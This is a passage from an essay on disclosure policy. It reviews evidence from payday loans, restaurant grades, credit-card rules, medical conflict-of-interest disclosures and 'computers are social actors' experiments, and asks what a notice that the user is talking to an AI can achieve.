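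A study of payday loans had a more encouraging result. These are small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday, and people who can't repay often take out another one and pay a new fee. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, ran a field experiment at a national chain of payday lenders. Some borrowers received their cash in an envelope printed with extra information. One version added up the dollar fees a borrower pays over successive pay periods and compared them with the fees on other kinds of credit. Another compared annual interest rates, and a third showed how long borrowers typically take to pay off the debt.

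J-PAL's *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States* reports that borrowers who saw the dollar fees borrowed $55 (23%) less per pay cycle than those who got no extra information. The interest-rate version cut borrowing by $38 and the repayment version by $28. Bertrand and Morse report that the dollar version also reduced the number of further payday loans people took out over the next four months by 11%. Borrowers still took out about nine in ten of the loans, and Bertrand and Morse don't claim that better disclosure could cure the problem, but printing the information on an envelope costs very little.

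The envelope worked by adding up costs that borrowers could already see but usually consider one at a time. American lenders have had to state the annual interest rate since the Truth in Lending Act of 1968, and borrowers can hardly miss the fee on a loan they have just taken. The envelope also arrived after they had settled on that day's loan. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013) argues that this timing was sensible, because people who walk into a payday lender have already decided to borrow and rarely reconsider. The envelope carried the due date, so they were likely to keep it and have the figures at hand when considering the next loan. This gives some support to reminders in bot disclosure. It gives less support to reminding people only that they are talking to a machine, since the dollar version of the envelope listed what the loan would cost and what other credit would cost instead.

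The hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows were for years the standard example of a successful disclosure, but part of that success is now in doubt. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post a card showing their latest inspection grade. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection records, tax data on restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions before and after the cards appeared in January 1998.

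They reported three changes. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue, which had not responded to hygiene before the cards, became about 5% higher on average for a restaurant with an A than for one with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. The hospital figures mattered most, because scores might have risen only because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away. Nearly thirty jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced debates over grading and found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in most of them.

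Ho and colleagues then obtained hospital data going back to 1983 and found a different explanation for the fall. In the mid-1990s, just before the grade cards were introduced, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mostly from contaminated eggs. Los Angeles was recovering from the outbreak when the cards went up, and so were neighbouring counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. Between 1997 and 1998, reported salmonella rates fell by 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. When the researchers applied Jin and Leslie's method to the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced the cards, they found the same apparent effect.

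Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading had spread to nearby counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the fall began in 1994, four years before the cards. Inspectors also needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and only later in a city as distant as San Diego. Handan-Nader and Ho's explanation is more convincing, and the 20% figure should no longer count as evidence that disclosure works.

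Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the scores or the revenue, so diners may well have responded to the grades. Later evidence from San Francisco supports that. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A special alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Diners used the information when it appeared on the page where they were already choosing a restaurant.

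### A notice and a limit in one law

The CARD Act, a 2009 American credit-card law, combined a disclosure with direct limits on fees. The disclosure, on the monthly statement, shows how long the debt will last and what it will cost if the cardholder pays only the minimum, and what monthly payment would clear it in three years. The limits stopped banks from charging a fee for spending over the credit limit unless the cardholder had agreed to the fee in advance, and capped most late fees at $25.

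Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. They used a difference-in-differences design, which here compares the change in fees on consumer credit cards, which the law covered, with the change in fees on small-business cards, which it did not. Small-business cards made a good comparison because banks market them in much the same way and check the owner's personal credit score. Fees on both had moved in parallel before the law, so a gap that opened when it took effect was probably due to the law.

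Fees for going over the credit limit dropped almost to zero on consumer cards. The researchers estimate that the fee rules together saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year. People with weak credit gained about $58 per account each year, and everyone else gained about $8. Banks had warned that they would have to raise interest rates to make up the loss. The researchers found no sign that they did, but couldn't rule out that banks recovered up to 61% of the lost fees from cardholders with weak credit.

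The repayment notice raised the share of accounts paying roughly the three-year amount by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. The researchers couldn't tell whether those cardholders would otherwise have paid less or more. Even assuming they would have paid nothing, the notice saved at most $57 million a year in interest, less than 0.5% of what the fee rules saved.

The notice and the fee rules dealt with different costs, so that ratio isn't a pure comparison of disclosure with prohibition. Still, the notice could have achieved far more than it did. About 35% of accounts were paying less than the three-year amount. Using the researchers' figure of about $24 saved a year per account that switches, moving all of them to that amount would have saved roughly $5 billion, so the notice achieved about 1% of what it could have. Some cardholders never saw it, because many banks put it only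 in the PDF statement, which people who bank online seldom open. Others presumably saw it but didn't have the money to pay more. The fee rules worked even for cardholders who had never heard of them or had no spare cash.

### When the seller changes instead

A disclosure can also change the behaviour of the organisation that has to make it. A company that must reveal something unattractive may fix it before customers react, which benefits even people who never read the disclosure.

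The standard example is trans fat, a fat found mainly in industrially hardened oils, which raises the risk of heart disease. From January 2006, American food companies had to list the amount on their nutrition labels. Many changed their recipes, and they had a clear target because they could list zero for a product with less than half a gram per serving. In *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019), Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues estimated that labelling reduced the trans-fat content of products by about 64%. That estimate rests on few studies, and companies also faced lawsuits, bad publicity and local bans, so labelling probably didn't cause the whole reduction. But the reduction is far larger than the 1.8% change that calorie labels made in what people chose, and shoppers benefited without having to do anything.

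Disclosure rules can also affect behaviour inside mutual funds. *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the law professors Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker, describes their interviews with 20 people who prepare or oversee the funds' legal disclosures. The interviewees agreed that few ordinary investors read a prospectus, but said a lawyer could point to it when a portfolio manager strayed from the strategy it described. Staff also had to check each year that the document still matched what the fund was doing.

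The interviewees were describing the value of their own work, and the study didn't measure whether investors ended up better off. Lytton and Tucker also say that the effect depends on credible enforcement and the threat of lawsuits. Even so, they identify a benefit that experiments on readers would miss. It arises because a prospectus describes what the fund will do, so someone can catch the fund doing otherwise. A bot notice says only that the other party is an AI, so a chatbot can give bad advice without contradicting it.

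Sellers can respond badly as well. Ho and colleagues mention research concluding that published report cards for heart surgery left patients worse off overall because hospitals became choosier about whom they operated on. A company whose bot notice made customers wary could respond by making the bot more accurate, but it would probably be cheaper to give it a warmer voice and a nicer name.

### Conditions for a disclosure that works

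Across these cases, disclosures had the most effect when the information was new to people, easy to interpret and available as they were choosing, when they had an alternative, and when the discloser had a reason to improve. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so this is only a pattern in a handful of cases. The CARD Act's repayment notice shows that meeting some of the conditions isn't enough. It came with the bill and gave people, in plain dollars, a figure few would have worked out themselves. But many cardholders had no spare money, and a bank that earns interest on unpaid balances has little reason to want faster repayment.

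In a chat window, "this is an AI" rarely tells users anything new, though it may in other settings. The payday envelopes suggest that restating a familiar fact can still change behaviour if the new wording makes its consequences clear. A provider could do something similar by saying how often the chatbot gets drug interactions wrong, whereas repeating that it is an AI doesn't tell users about any consequence.

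The notice also tends to come at the wrong moment. Diners see a hygiene card in the window as they decide whether to go in, but chatbot users see the notice before the first message, when they have no advice to accept or reject. A user who asks whether to take ibuprofen makes that decision later, after closing the chat. Early notice is more useful on a phone call, where a caller who learns at once that she is speaking to a machine can hang up or withhold her date of birth, though it helps her less in deciding what to believe.

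An AI disclosure is easy to understand, but its implications are unclear. Letter grades and calorie counts let people compare options, whereas the label "AI" doesn't rank a chatbot against other chatbots or against the employee who might have answered instead. Like the colour-coded terrorism alert, the disclosure is accurate but gives no guidance on how to respond. One user may read it as a warning and another as a sign of up-to-date technology.

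The availability of alternatives varies more than any of the other conditions. A diner can walk to the next restaurant, but the tenant with the midnight deadline has nobody else to ask, and a customer whose bank has replaced its whole helpline with a bot can't choose to talk to a person, however clearly the bank labels the bot. A notice would be more useful if it came with a way to reach a human, which Article 50(1) doesn't require.

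The notice's main weakness is that it doesn't reward companies for improving their bots. Manufacturers could reduce the trans fat in their products and print a lower number on the label, and restaurants could clean their kitchens and earn an A. A company can avoid a bot notice only by going back to human staff. A pharmacy that halves its chatbot's error rate has to display the same banner as before.

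## What medical disclosures do to trust and decisions

Calorie counts and hygiene grades help people judge a product, but a bot notice tells them about an adviser. A closer precedent is a patient learning that her doctor takes money from a company whose drugs he prescribes. This is a conflict of interest because the doctor stands to gain from decisions he is supposed to make for her sake. The American Medical Association and the US Congress have responded to such conflicts by requiring disclosure. Researchers have since tested disclosure in laboratories, on a ferry and in a hospital, often measuring trust separately from what people did.

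### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse and leave its recipients worse off. Their experiment used jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the procedure in detail.

The researchers divided 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University into advisers and estimators. In each of six rounds, an adviser examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The estimator received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down a guess. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.

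In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so they earned the most when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these two groups, the form stated in large bold type, just below the suggested value, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was. The other group's form left this out. Every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate, so the researchers could measure how far the advice differed from what the adviser believed.

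| Average per round | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, since suggestions rose by $4.00 and guesses by only $1.33, but not enough to protect themselves. The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess under disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off than without disclosure, some too high and others too low. This increase in error was statistically significant. The fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed significance, and the extra discounting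 could have been chance.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is moral licensing, in which an adviser who would normally hold back out of duty feels free to push harder because the client has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser inflates a suggestion because he expects the client to discount it. If he wants her to guess $20 and expects her to take a quarter off his figure, he has to suggest about $26.67. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

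In the coin task, students tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion was sometimes closer to the truth than an honest one. Cain's second experiment avoided this problem by asking 261 people about the sale prices of real houses near the campus. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds and copied out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000 on average, those with a hidden conflict $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict $255,394. Estimators now discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. Even so, Cain reports that disclosure affected the two sides' earnings much as it had in the coin task.

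The finding about advisers has replicated better than the finding about the people they advise. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records a 2019 direct replication as successful. But that replication found little or no evidence that disclosure made advisees less accurate or led them to discount the advice more.

Anyone may find it hard to discount biased advice by the right amount, because knowing which way an adviser is biased doesn't tell them how much to adjust. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up, or down. Their answers still moved towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

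### Following advice one trusts less

A disclosure can lower trust and still increase reliance. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers in Pittsburgh and had one of each pair choose between two dice to roll for prizes. Die A offered much better prizes, and 98% of people in a pilot preferred it. The chooser could see both lists of prizes. In the groups with a conflict of interest, the other partner advised the chooser and won a roll only if the chooser took die B.

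When the adviser recommended B, 53% of choosers took it if the adviser kept quiet about the conflict, and 81% took it if the adviser disclosed the conflict. Yet choosers who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less (2.86 versus 3.35 on a five-point scale), were less pleased with their choice and felt more uncomfortable about refusing. With prizes worth up to $50, disclosure raised the share who followed the bad advice from 36% to 82%.

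Sah and colleagues think the disclosure worked as a request for a favour. An adviser who says "I get nothing if you choose A" in person is describing an incentive, but also seems to be asking for help. In a further experiment, 84% of choosers complied when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 52% when choosers read about it in their own instructions, although both groups trusted the advice about equally. Choosing after the adviser had left also reduced the pressure but didn't remove it. Among choosers who did so, 15% followed the bad advice without a disclosure and 59% with one. They knew the adviser would still lose a voucher if they refused.

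Few patients feel obliged to help a surgeon earn more, so the pressure in medicine may take another form. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2019), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, suggest that after a doctor discloses a conflict of interest, refusing the doctor's advice looks like an accusation. A patient can normally turn down a clinical trial because she dislikes risk or is happy with her current medication. Once her doctor has mentioned a referral fee, he may take her refusal to mean that she thinks he is corrupt.

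The first three experiments used recordings of a doctor recommending a treatment. In all three, disclosing a conflict of interest lowered trust and made participants worry more about seeming to accuse the doctor. Their willingness to follow the advice stayed about the same in one experiment and fell in the other two. In the largest, with 785 people, it fell from 3.73 to 3.14 on a five-point scale when the doctor disclosed the conflict himself, and to 2.89 when a receptionist handed over the information on paper.

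The result changed when people had to refuse someone in person. On a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut, a man offered 253 passengers either $5 in cash or entry in a lottery worth $4.72 on average for filling in a survey. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, and when he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a small bonus if they picked it, 42% did, although they trusted him less.

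*Insinuation Anxiety* argues that people imagining a consultation underestimate how awkward a real refusal would be. That seems likely, but choosing the lottery to avoid embarrassment cost a passenger only 28 cents on average. A patient deciding whether to have an operation has far more reason to put up with an awkward moment.

Disclosing a bias can increase trust. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, describes recordings of more than 250 consultations in which men learned that they had early prostate cancer. Surgery and radiotherapy are both reasonable treatments at that stage, and some of the surgeons admitted that, as surgeons, they were biased towards surgery. Of their patients, 71% had surgery, compared with 26% of the other patients. Those surgeons may have differed in other ways, so the researchers also randomly assigned about 450 men to watch an actor play the surgeon with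 or without the admission. The gap was smaller, but 74% of the men who heard the admission chose surgery, compared with 65% of those who didn't. The men who heard the admission, which also reminds patients that they are talking to a surgeon, trusted his expertise more.

### Letters to real patients

*Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) tested disclosure on 1,903 outpatients who were about to see their own doctors at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital. Each doctor had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the previous year. The researchers randomly chose which patients would find this information in their appointment letters, and some of those letters also explained the risks or benefits of such payments. Sah explains that the hospital sent the information before the visit to give patients time to think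 and to spare them the pressure of hearing it from the doctor.

Patients who received the letters knew significantly more about their doctors' payments, and Sah puts awareness at 57%. But trust in the doctor and in the hospital did not differ significantly between the groups, and patients who received a letter missed or cancelled no more appointments than other patients. Of those who remembered the letter, only 6% said it had affected their opinion of their doctor.

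Sah suspects that patients talked themselves back into trusting a doctor they needed, since finding another is hard for someone who is ill. The patients may also have judged the information sensibly. Hearing that her surgeon advises a company tells someone with a bad knee little about her own treatment, unless she also knows whether he plans to use that company's implant. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Attendance is also a weak measure of reliance, since a patient can keep her appointment and then turn down the drug.

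A survey of the general public found that trust in physicians fell after the US government began publishing drug and device companies' payments to doctors on the Open Payments website in September 2014. For *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed people around the time of the launch and again two years later, and analysed the answers of the 1,388 who had kept the same doctor. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had already published such payments, so the researchers compared the change in trust there with the change elsewhere.

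Relative to those three states, trust in one's own doctor fell by 0.56 points from an average of 20.5 on a scale from 5 to 25. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. Only 144 respondents lived in the comparison states, and something else could have changed there over the two years. The declines are surprising because only about 3% of respondents knew whether their own doctor had received payments. Kanter and colleagues suggest that people were reacting to news stories about doctors who had received very large sums.

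This fall in trust doesn't seem to match which doctors took payments. About 65% of respondents saw doctors who had taken payments, but hardly anyone knew whether their own doctor had, so doctors who took nothing probably lost trust along with those who took a great deal. The few respondents who knew that their doctor had received no payments trusted that doctor 1.56 points more than respondents who didn't know either way trusted theirs.

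The hospital trial and the national survey may conflict less than they seem to. Judging by the survey's margins of error, its fall of 0.56 points is about 0.15 standard deviations. If half of the 867 patients who answered the hospital trial's trust questions had received a disclosure, the trial would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting a fall of that size. It could easily have missed one, although Sah describes it as able to detect even small differences in trust.

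### Why the laboratory and the hospital disagree

In the experiments that found the most striking effects, the adviser disclosed the conflict in person, moments before the decision, to someone who had little else to think about. The Cleveland patients read the disclosure in a letter at home. By the time a doctor recommended anything, they also had symptoms, test results and perhaps years of acquaintance to consider. The letter was meant to remove the social pressure found on the ferry, and may have done so, but it also separated the disclosure from the advice it was supposed to help patients judge.

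Another difference is that choosers in the dice experiments rated one recommendation from a stranger, while the hospital's patients rated a doctor they might have known for years. Neither the hospital trial nor the national survey recorded what doctors recommended, so neither could show whether moral licensing led some doctors to prescribe more of a sponsor's drug after the letters went out.

Laboratory studies also disagree. Some found that disclosure improves advice when clients get feedback or can punish a bad adviser. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that advisers in those studies knew the true value to within a narrow range and often gave figures outside it. Clients could then see that the adviser had lied, or the system punished the liar automatically. Most biased doctors, however, believe what they say, and a patient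 whose treatment fails can rarely tell whether the cause was bias or bad luck.

Sah is more hopeful, reporting that disclosure improved advice when it reminded professionals to put clients first and worsened it when the prevailing norm was to seek profit. Cain and Banker reply that advisers in the medical versions of those experiments knew which option was better, so the results show that disclosure reduced lying, not that it reduced unintentional bias. Their objection is a good one, and it matters for chatbots because a user who gets a plausible but wrong answer about ibuprofen usually gets no feedback.

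### Consent forms, decision aids and drug warnings

Doctors also have to tell patients what a treatment involves. Under the doctrine of informed consent, a patient's agreement counts only if she knows the main risks and alternatives. In 1980 Barrie Cassileth and colleagues tested 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing a consent form for chemotherapy, radiotherapy or surgery. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the procedure, and only 55% could name even one major risk. In a 2015 review of studies of people in clinical trials, Nguyen Thanh Tam and colleagues found that about three-quarters understood that they could withdraw, but only about half understood that their treatment would be assigned at random. A signed form is therefore poor evidence that a patient knows what she agreed to, though the disclosure may still respect her right to be told.

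Decision aids do better than disclosures of bias. These are booklets, videos or websites that set out a patient's options, give the chances of each outcome and help the patient work out which outcomes matter most to them. A man with early prostate cancer might see how many men in 100 are alive ten years after surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring alone, and how many become incontinent. Those figures help him compare his options, which a surgeon's admission of bias doesn't.

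The 2024 edition of Cochrane's review of decision aids, by Dawn Stacey and colleagues, covers 209 trials with more than 107,000 people. Compared with usual care, the aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100. Patients who used them were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. Fewer trials measured that last outcome, but it is the closest of the three to what a disclosure is meant to achieve.

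Drug warnings show what can happen when a message mainly urges caution. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest warning for antidepressants. In pooled trials, about 4% of children and adolescents taking the drugs had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. None had died by suicide. The agency wanted doctors to keep treating young patients but watch them more closely.

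In a 2014 *BMJ* study, Christine Lu and colleagues examined the records of eleven American health plans. After the warnings and the heavy news coverage, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31% lower than the earlier trend predicted. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, a stand-in the researchers used for suicide attempts, rose by about 22%. Deaths by suicide did not change. They concluded that the warnings might have deprived some depressed young people of treatment they needed.

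Catherine Barber and colleagues replied that drug poisonings were a poor measure of suicide attempts, because many poisonings aren't attempts, many attempts involve other drugs, and other records of self-harm showed no similar rise. A 2024 review by Stephen Soumerai, an author of the *BMJ* study, and colleagues again found that depression was diagnosed and treated less after the warnings, and argued that the warnings had done harm. The fall in prescribing is well supported, but it is much less certain how many of the missing prescriptions would have helped, or whether the warnings led to more suicide attempts. Either way, the episode shows the risk of making people warier without helping them tell who should still get treatment.

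### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot user is unlikely to feel the pressure to comply that the ferry passengers felt. She can ignore the advice without embarrassing anyone, and she usually decides after closing the window. People may still be polite to machines, but a user doesn't learn from a bot notice that the machine will lose a bonus if she refuses. Sah and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence that bot notices will increase compliance as the disclosures in their study did.

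The surgeon's admission is more worrying because it made his advice more persuasive by drawing attention to his expertise. A notice that the user is talking to an AI could have the same effect on someone who assumes the system has absorbed every medical textbook.

The effects on advisers could also carry over to the company that runs a chatbot, though not to the software itself. A pharmacy manager who would hesitate to let a disguised bot push the more expensive painkiller may feel that doing so with a labelled bot is fair. Strategic exaggeration could happen without anyone intending it. If sales fell after the banner appeared, the company could try several versions of the chatbot and keep the one that sold most. These are conjectures, since the experiments on advisers tested people. But a study that shows users the same chatbot with and without a notice would miss both effects.

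The comparison is weakest on the information disclosed. "I earn more if you guess high" reveals the adviser's motive and the direction of the bias, and people still struggled to correct for it. A notice that the adviser is an AI reveals neither. The pharmacy may have set up its chatbot to recommend its own brand of ibuprofen, or to avoid sending customers to a doctor when it could sell them something. A human assistant on commission would have a conflict of interest here, but the chatbot earns no commission, so a customer told she is talking to a machine might conclude that nobody gains from the answer.

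## Social responses to machines that users know are machines

Defenders of bot disclosure as a protection assume that people who know they are talking to a machine will be less likely to trust it when they shouldn't. A notice could do little if people treated a machine like a person no matter what they knew about it. Since the 1960s, researchers have studied whether people do this, mostly with participants who knew they were using a computer.

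### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements into questions. The program searched each sentence for a keyword, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. A user who typed that she was unhappy could get a question about how long she had been unhappy. If the program found no keyword, it could display a stock line prompting her to go on.

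Weizenbaum noted at the time that some users were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he worried more about users who did know. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording conversations with ELIZA, users accused him of wanting to spy on their intimate thoughts. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

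The stories don't fully support that conclusion. The secretary may have just disliked having her boss look over her shoulder. Most people would object to someone reading their diary, though they don't think the diary understands them. To test whether people treat a machine as a conversation partner, researchers had to find a social rule that makes sense only with a person and check whether people follow it with a machine.

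### Manners, favours and teammates

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others at Stanford University ran dozens of experiments on whether people treat computers as they treat each other, under the slogan "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass (1996) describe the method in *The Media Equation*. They took a published finding about how people treat each other, replaced "person" with "computer", and ran the experiment again. If participants still followed the rule for treating people, that counted as a social response to the machine.

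One such rule is that people judge someone's performance more kindly when he asks them about it himself than when a third party asks. Reeves and Nass sat 22 people, one at a time, in front of a black-and-white computer that showed only text and buttons. It presented 20 facts about American life, tested the participants, marked their answers and displayed a message praising its own teaching. Half the participants then rated the session on the same computer, and the other half answered the same questions on a different computer across the room.

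People who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it significantly higher than the comparison group did, scoring it better on 20 of 22 adjectives such as "fair" and "helpful". Their answers also varied less, as answers tend to when people are being polite. The result held when the comparison group used a paper questionnaire, and when the computer gave its lesson aloud, though the voice made people no more polite than text did.

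The participants all used computers daily, and many could program. When the researchers explained the prediction, every participant denied having changed an answer to be polite to a computer and said they never would. Reeves and Nass took this as a sign that the politeness was automatic and unconscious. People who hadn't been polite would have said the same, so the denials support that interpretation only because the two groups' ratings differed.

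*How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) measured how much work people would do for a computer, which takes more effort than giving it a rating. Fogg and Nass randomly assigned 76 people to four groups. Each person first used a computer that appeared to search the web for them and returned either very useful or mediocre information. Then a computer asked them to help build a colour palette by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run the search, and half on an identical one.

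After useful help, people did an average of 11.0 comparisons for the machine that had helped them and 5.9 for a different one. They also spent 104 seconds on the task instead of 60 and made fewer mistakes. After poor help, people made more mistakes for the same machine than for a fresh one, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. This pattern rules out the explanation that people simply work better on a computer they are used to. It doesn't quite prove gratitude, since someone who has seen a machine search well might reasonably expect work on its palette to be more worthwhile.

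*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment that bears more directly on trust. The researchers asked 56 students to rank twelve items, such as a torch and a mirror, by their value for surviving in a desert. A computer then discussed each item with them and offered its own ranking. The researchers had made this ranking by reordering each student's own in a fixed way, so that every student faced the same amount of disagreement. They told some students that they and the computer would receive a single shared evaluation. Independently of this, they told some students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer".

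Students who expected a shared evaluation rated the computer's information more highly and described themselves as more open to its influence, on a scale that included trust in what it told them. They also moved their final rankings significantly closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect. Nass and colleagues attributed the results to team spirit, but students who expected their marks to depend on the computer's answers also had a practical reason to agree with it. The study is relevant to disclosure because telling students how they would be marked changed how far they followed advice from something they knew was a machine, even though the machine and its advice stayed the same.

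*Silicon sycophants* (1997), a study of flattery by Fogg and Nass, came closest to testing whether disclosure changes how people respond. Its 41 participants worked with a computer that gave them praise they believed they had earned, praise that the researchers had told them in advance was unrelated to their work, or plain feedback. Those who knew the praise was empty still felt better and thought more highly of the computer than those who got plain feedback, and they responded much like those who believed the praise was sincere.

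### Competing explanations

Which notice might work depends partly on why people respond socially to machines they know are machines. If they do so out of habit, a reminder could interrupt it. If they have concluded that the system has feelings or intentions, they need information about how it works. If they are being polite to the people who built it, the notice should say who those people are.

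Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argue that people respond socially to computers out of habit. On their account, certain humanlike cues, such as using words, responding to what the user has just done, or filling a role like teacher, trigger social rules that people have practised all their lives, and people then stop looking for signs that the rules don't apply. Reeves and Nass add an evolutionary explanation, that human brains developed when anything that behaved socially was a person. They accept that people can treat a computer purely as a tool, but say that this takes effort, is hard to keep up, and rarely happens when people are tired or distracted.

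Notices could still have some effect under this account. Reeves and Nass write that people fall back on the habit of responding socially when there is no significant warning. They compare resisting it to telling oneself during a frightening film that it's only a film, which helps for a moment but makes the plot hard to follow. A reminder that the user is talking to an AI might work the same way, though its effect would probably be just as brief.

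The rival explanation is anthropomorphism, the sincere belief that a machine has human qualities. Nass used that word for his early results in a 1992 talk, *Computers Are Social Actors*, but he and Moon later argued that it could not explain them, since experienced users insisted that computers don't warrant such treatment. Many users of today's chatbots are more willing to admit that they treat them politely. EnterpriseAM reports a December 2024 survey in which 70% of users said they were polite to chatbots. Most of them said it simply felt polite, and 18% were polite in case AI becomes sentient. In another survey, Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 68% of those who use manners with AI said "it's just my way".

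A person who explains their politeness to a machine by saying "it's just my way" is openly describing a habit, which fits neither unconscious politeness nor a belief that the machine has feelings. Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, treat mindless and deliberate social responses as complementary, which seems right. One user may thank a chatbot without thinking, while another has decided after months of conversation that it cares about her. A banner saying the chatbot is an AI would not contradict either user.

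Many people first object that participants in the politeness experiment were being polite to the programmer. When Reeves and Nass asked, nobody reported having thought about a programmer. Their better argument is that participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both, so politeness to that person would have raised both machines' ratings equally. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested the objection by giving everyone the same session at a computer and telling some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, so the first group can't have been thinking of the programmers all along.

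Participants might also have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Reeves and Nass reply that everyone believed the study was about learning with computers, and that nobody guessed it concerned politeness. But being sent across the room to another machine may suggest that someone wants an independent opinion, even to a person who doesn't know the hypothesis. The favours experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants would have had to work out that they should try harder for a helpful machine and make more mistakes for an unhelpful one.

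Reeves and Nass rely on participants' self-reports more than their theory allows. They say that people cannot report their social responses to computers, because the responses are unconscious, but then rule out make-believe and thoughts of the programmer partly because nobody reported them. This objection does not undermine the argument from the shared programmer, since people can easily report how many programmers they think there were. The case against make-believe is weaker, and a participant absorbed in a lesson may have played along with the computer.

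Some behaviour that looks social may also come from beliefs about machines. *Who Accommodates Whom?* describes earlier research in which people copied a computer's sentence structure more than a human partner's. The researchers thought participants were simplifying their language for a partner with limited abilities, as they might for a foreigner. If they were right, participants copied the computer more because they knew it was a machine, so greater accommodation of this kind does not always mean that users have forgotten what they are talking to.

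### Whether the effect has lasted

For almost thirty years nobody repeated the politeness experiment exactly. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, used the original scripts with 132 people from Radboud University's participant pool in the Netherlands. In the original, by her account, people who rated the computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6, and people who rated it on a different computer gave it 4.5. In her replication, both groups gave it an average of 5.7. She also did not find the second sign of politeness, less varied answers.

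The original study had about ten people per group, and its reported statistics imply a gap of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, twice the usual threshold for a large effect. With groups that small, a gap had to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to reach significance, so any significant effect would have to be large. Heyselaar's estimate is −0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.3. That interval rules out an effect close to the original size, but not a small politeness effect.

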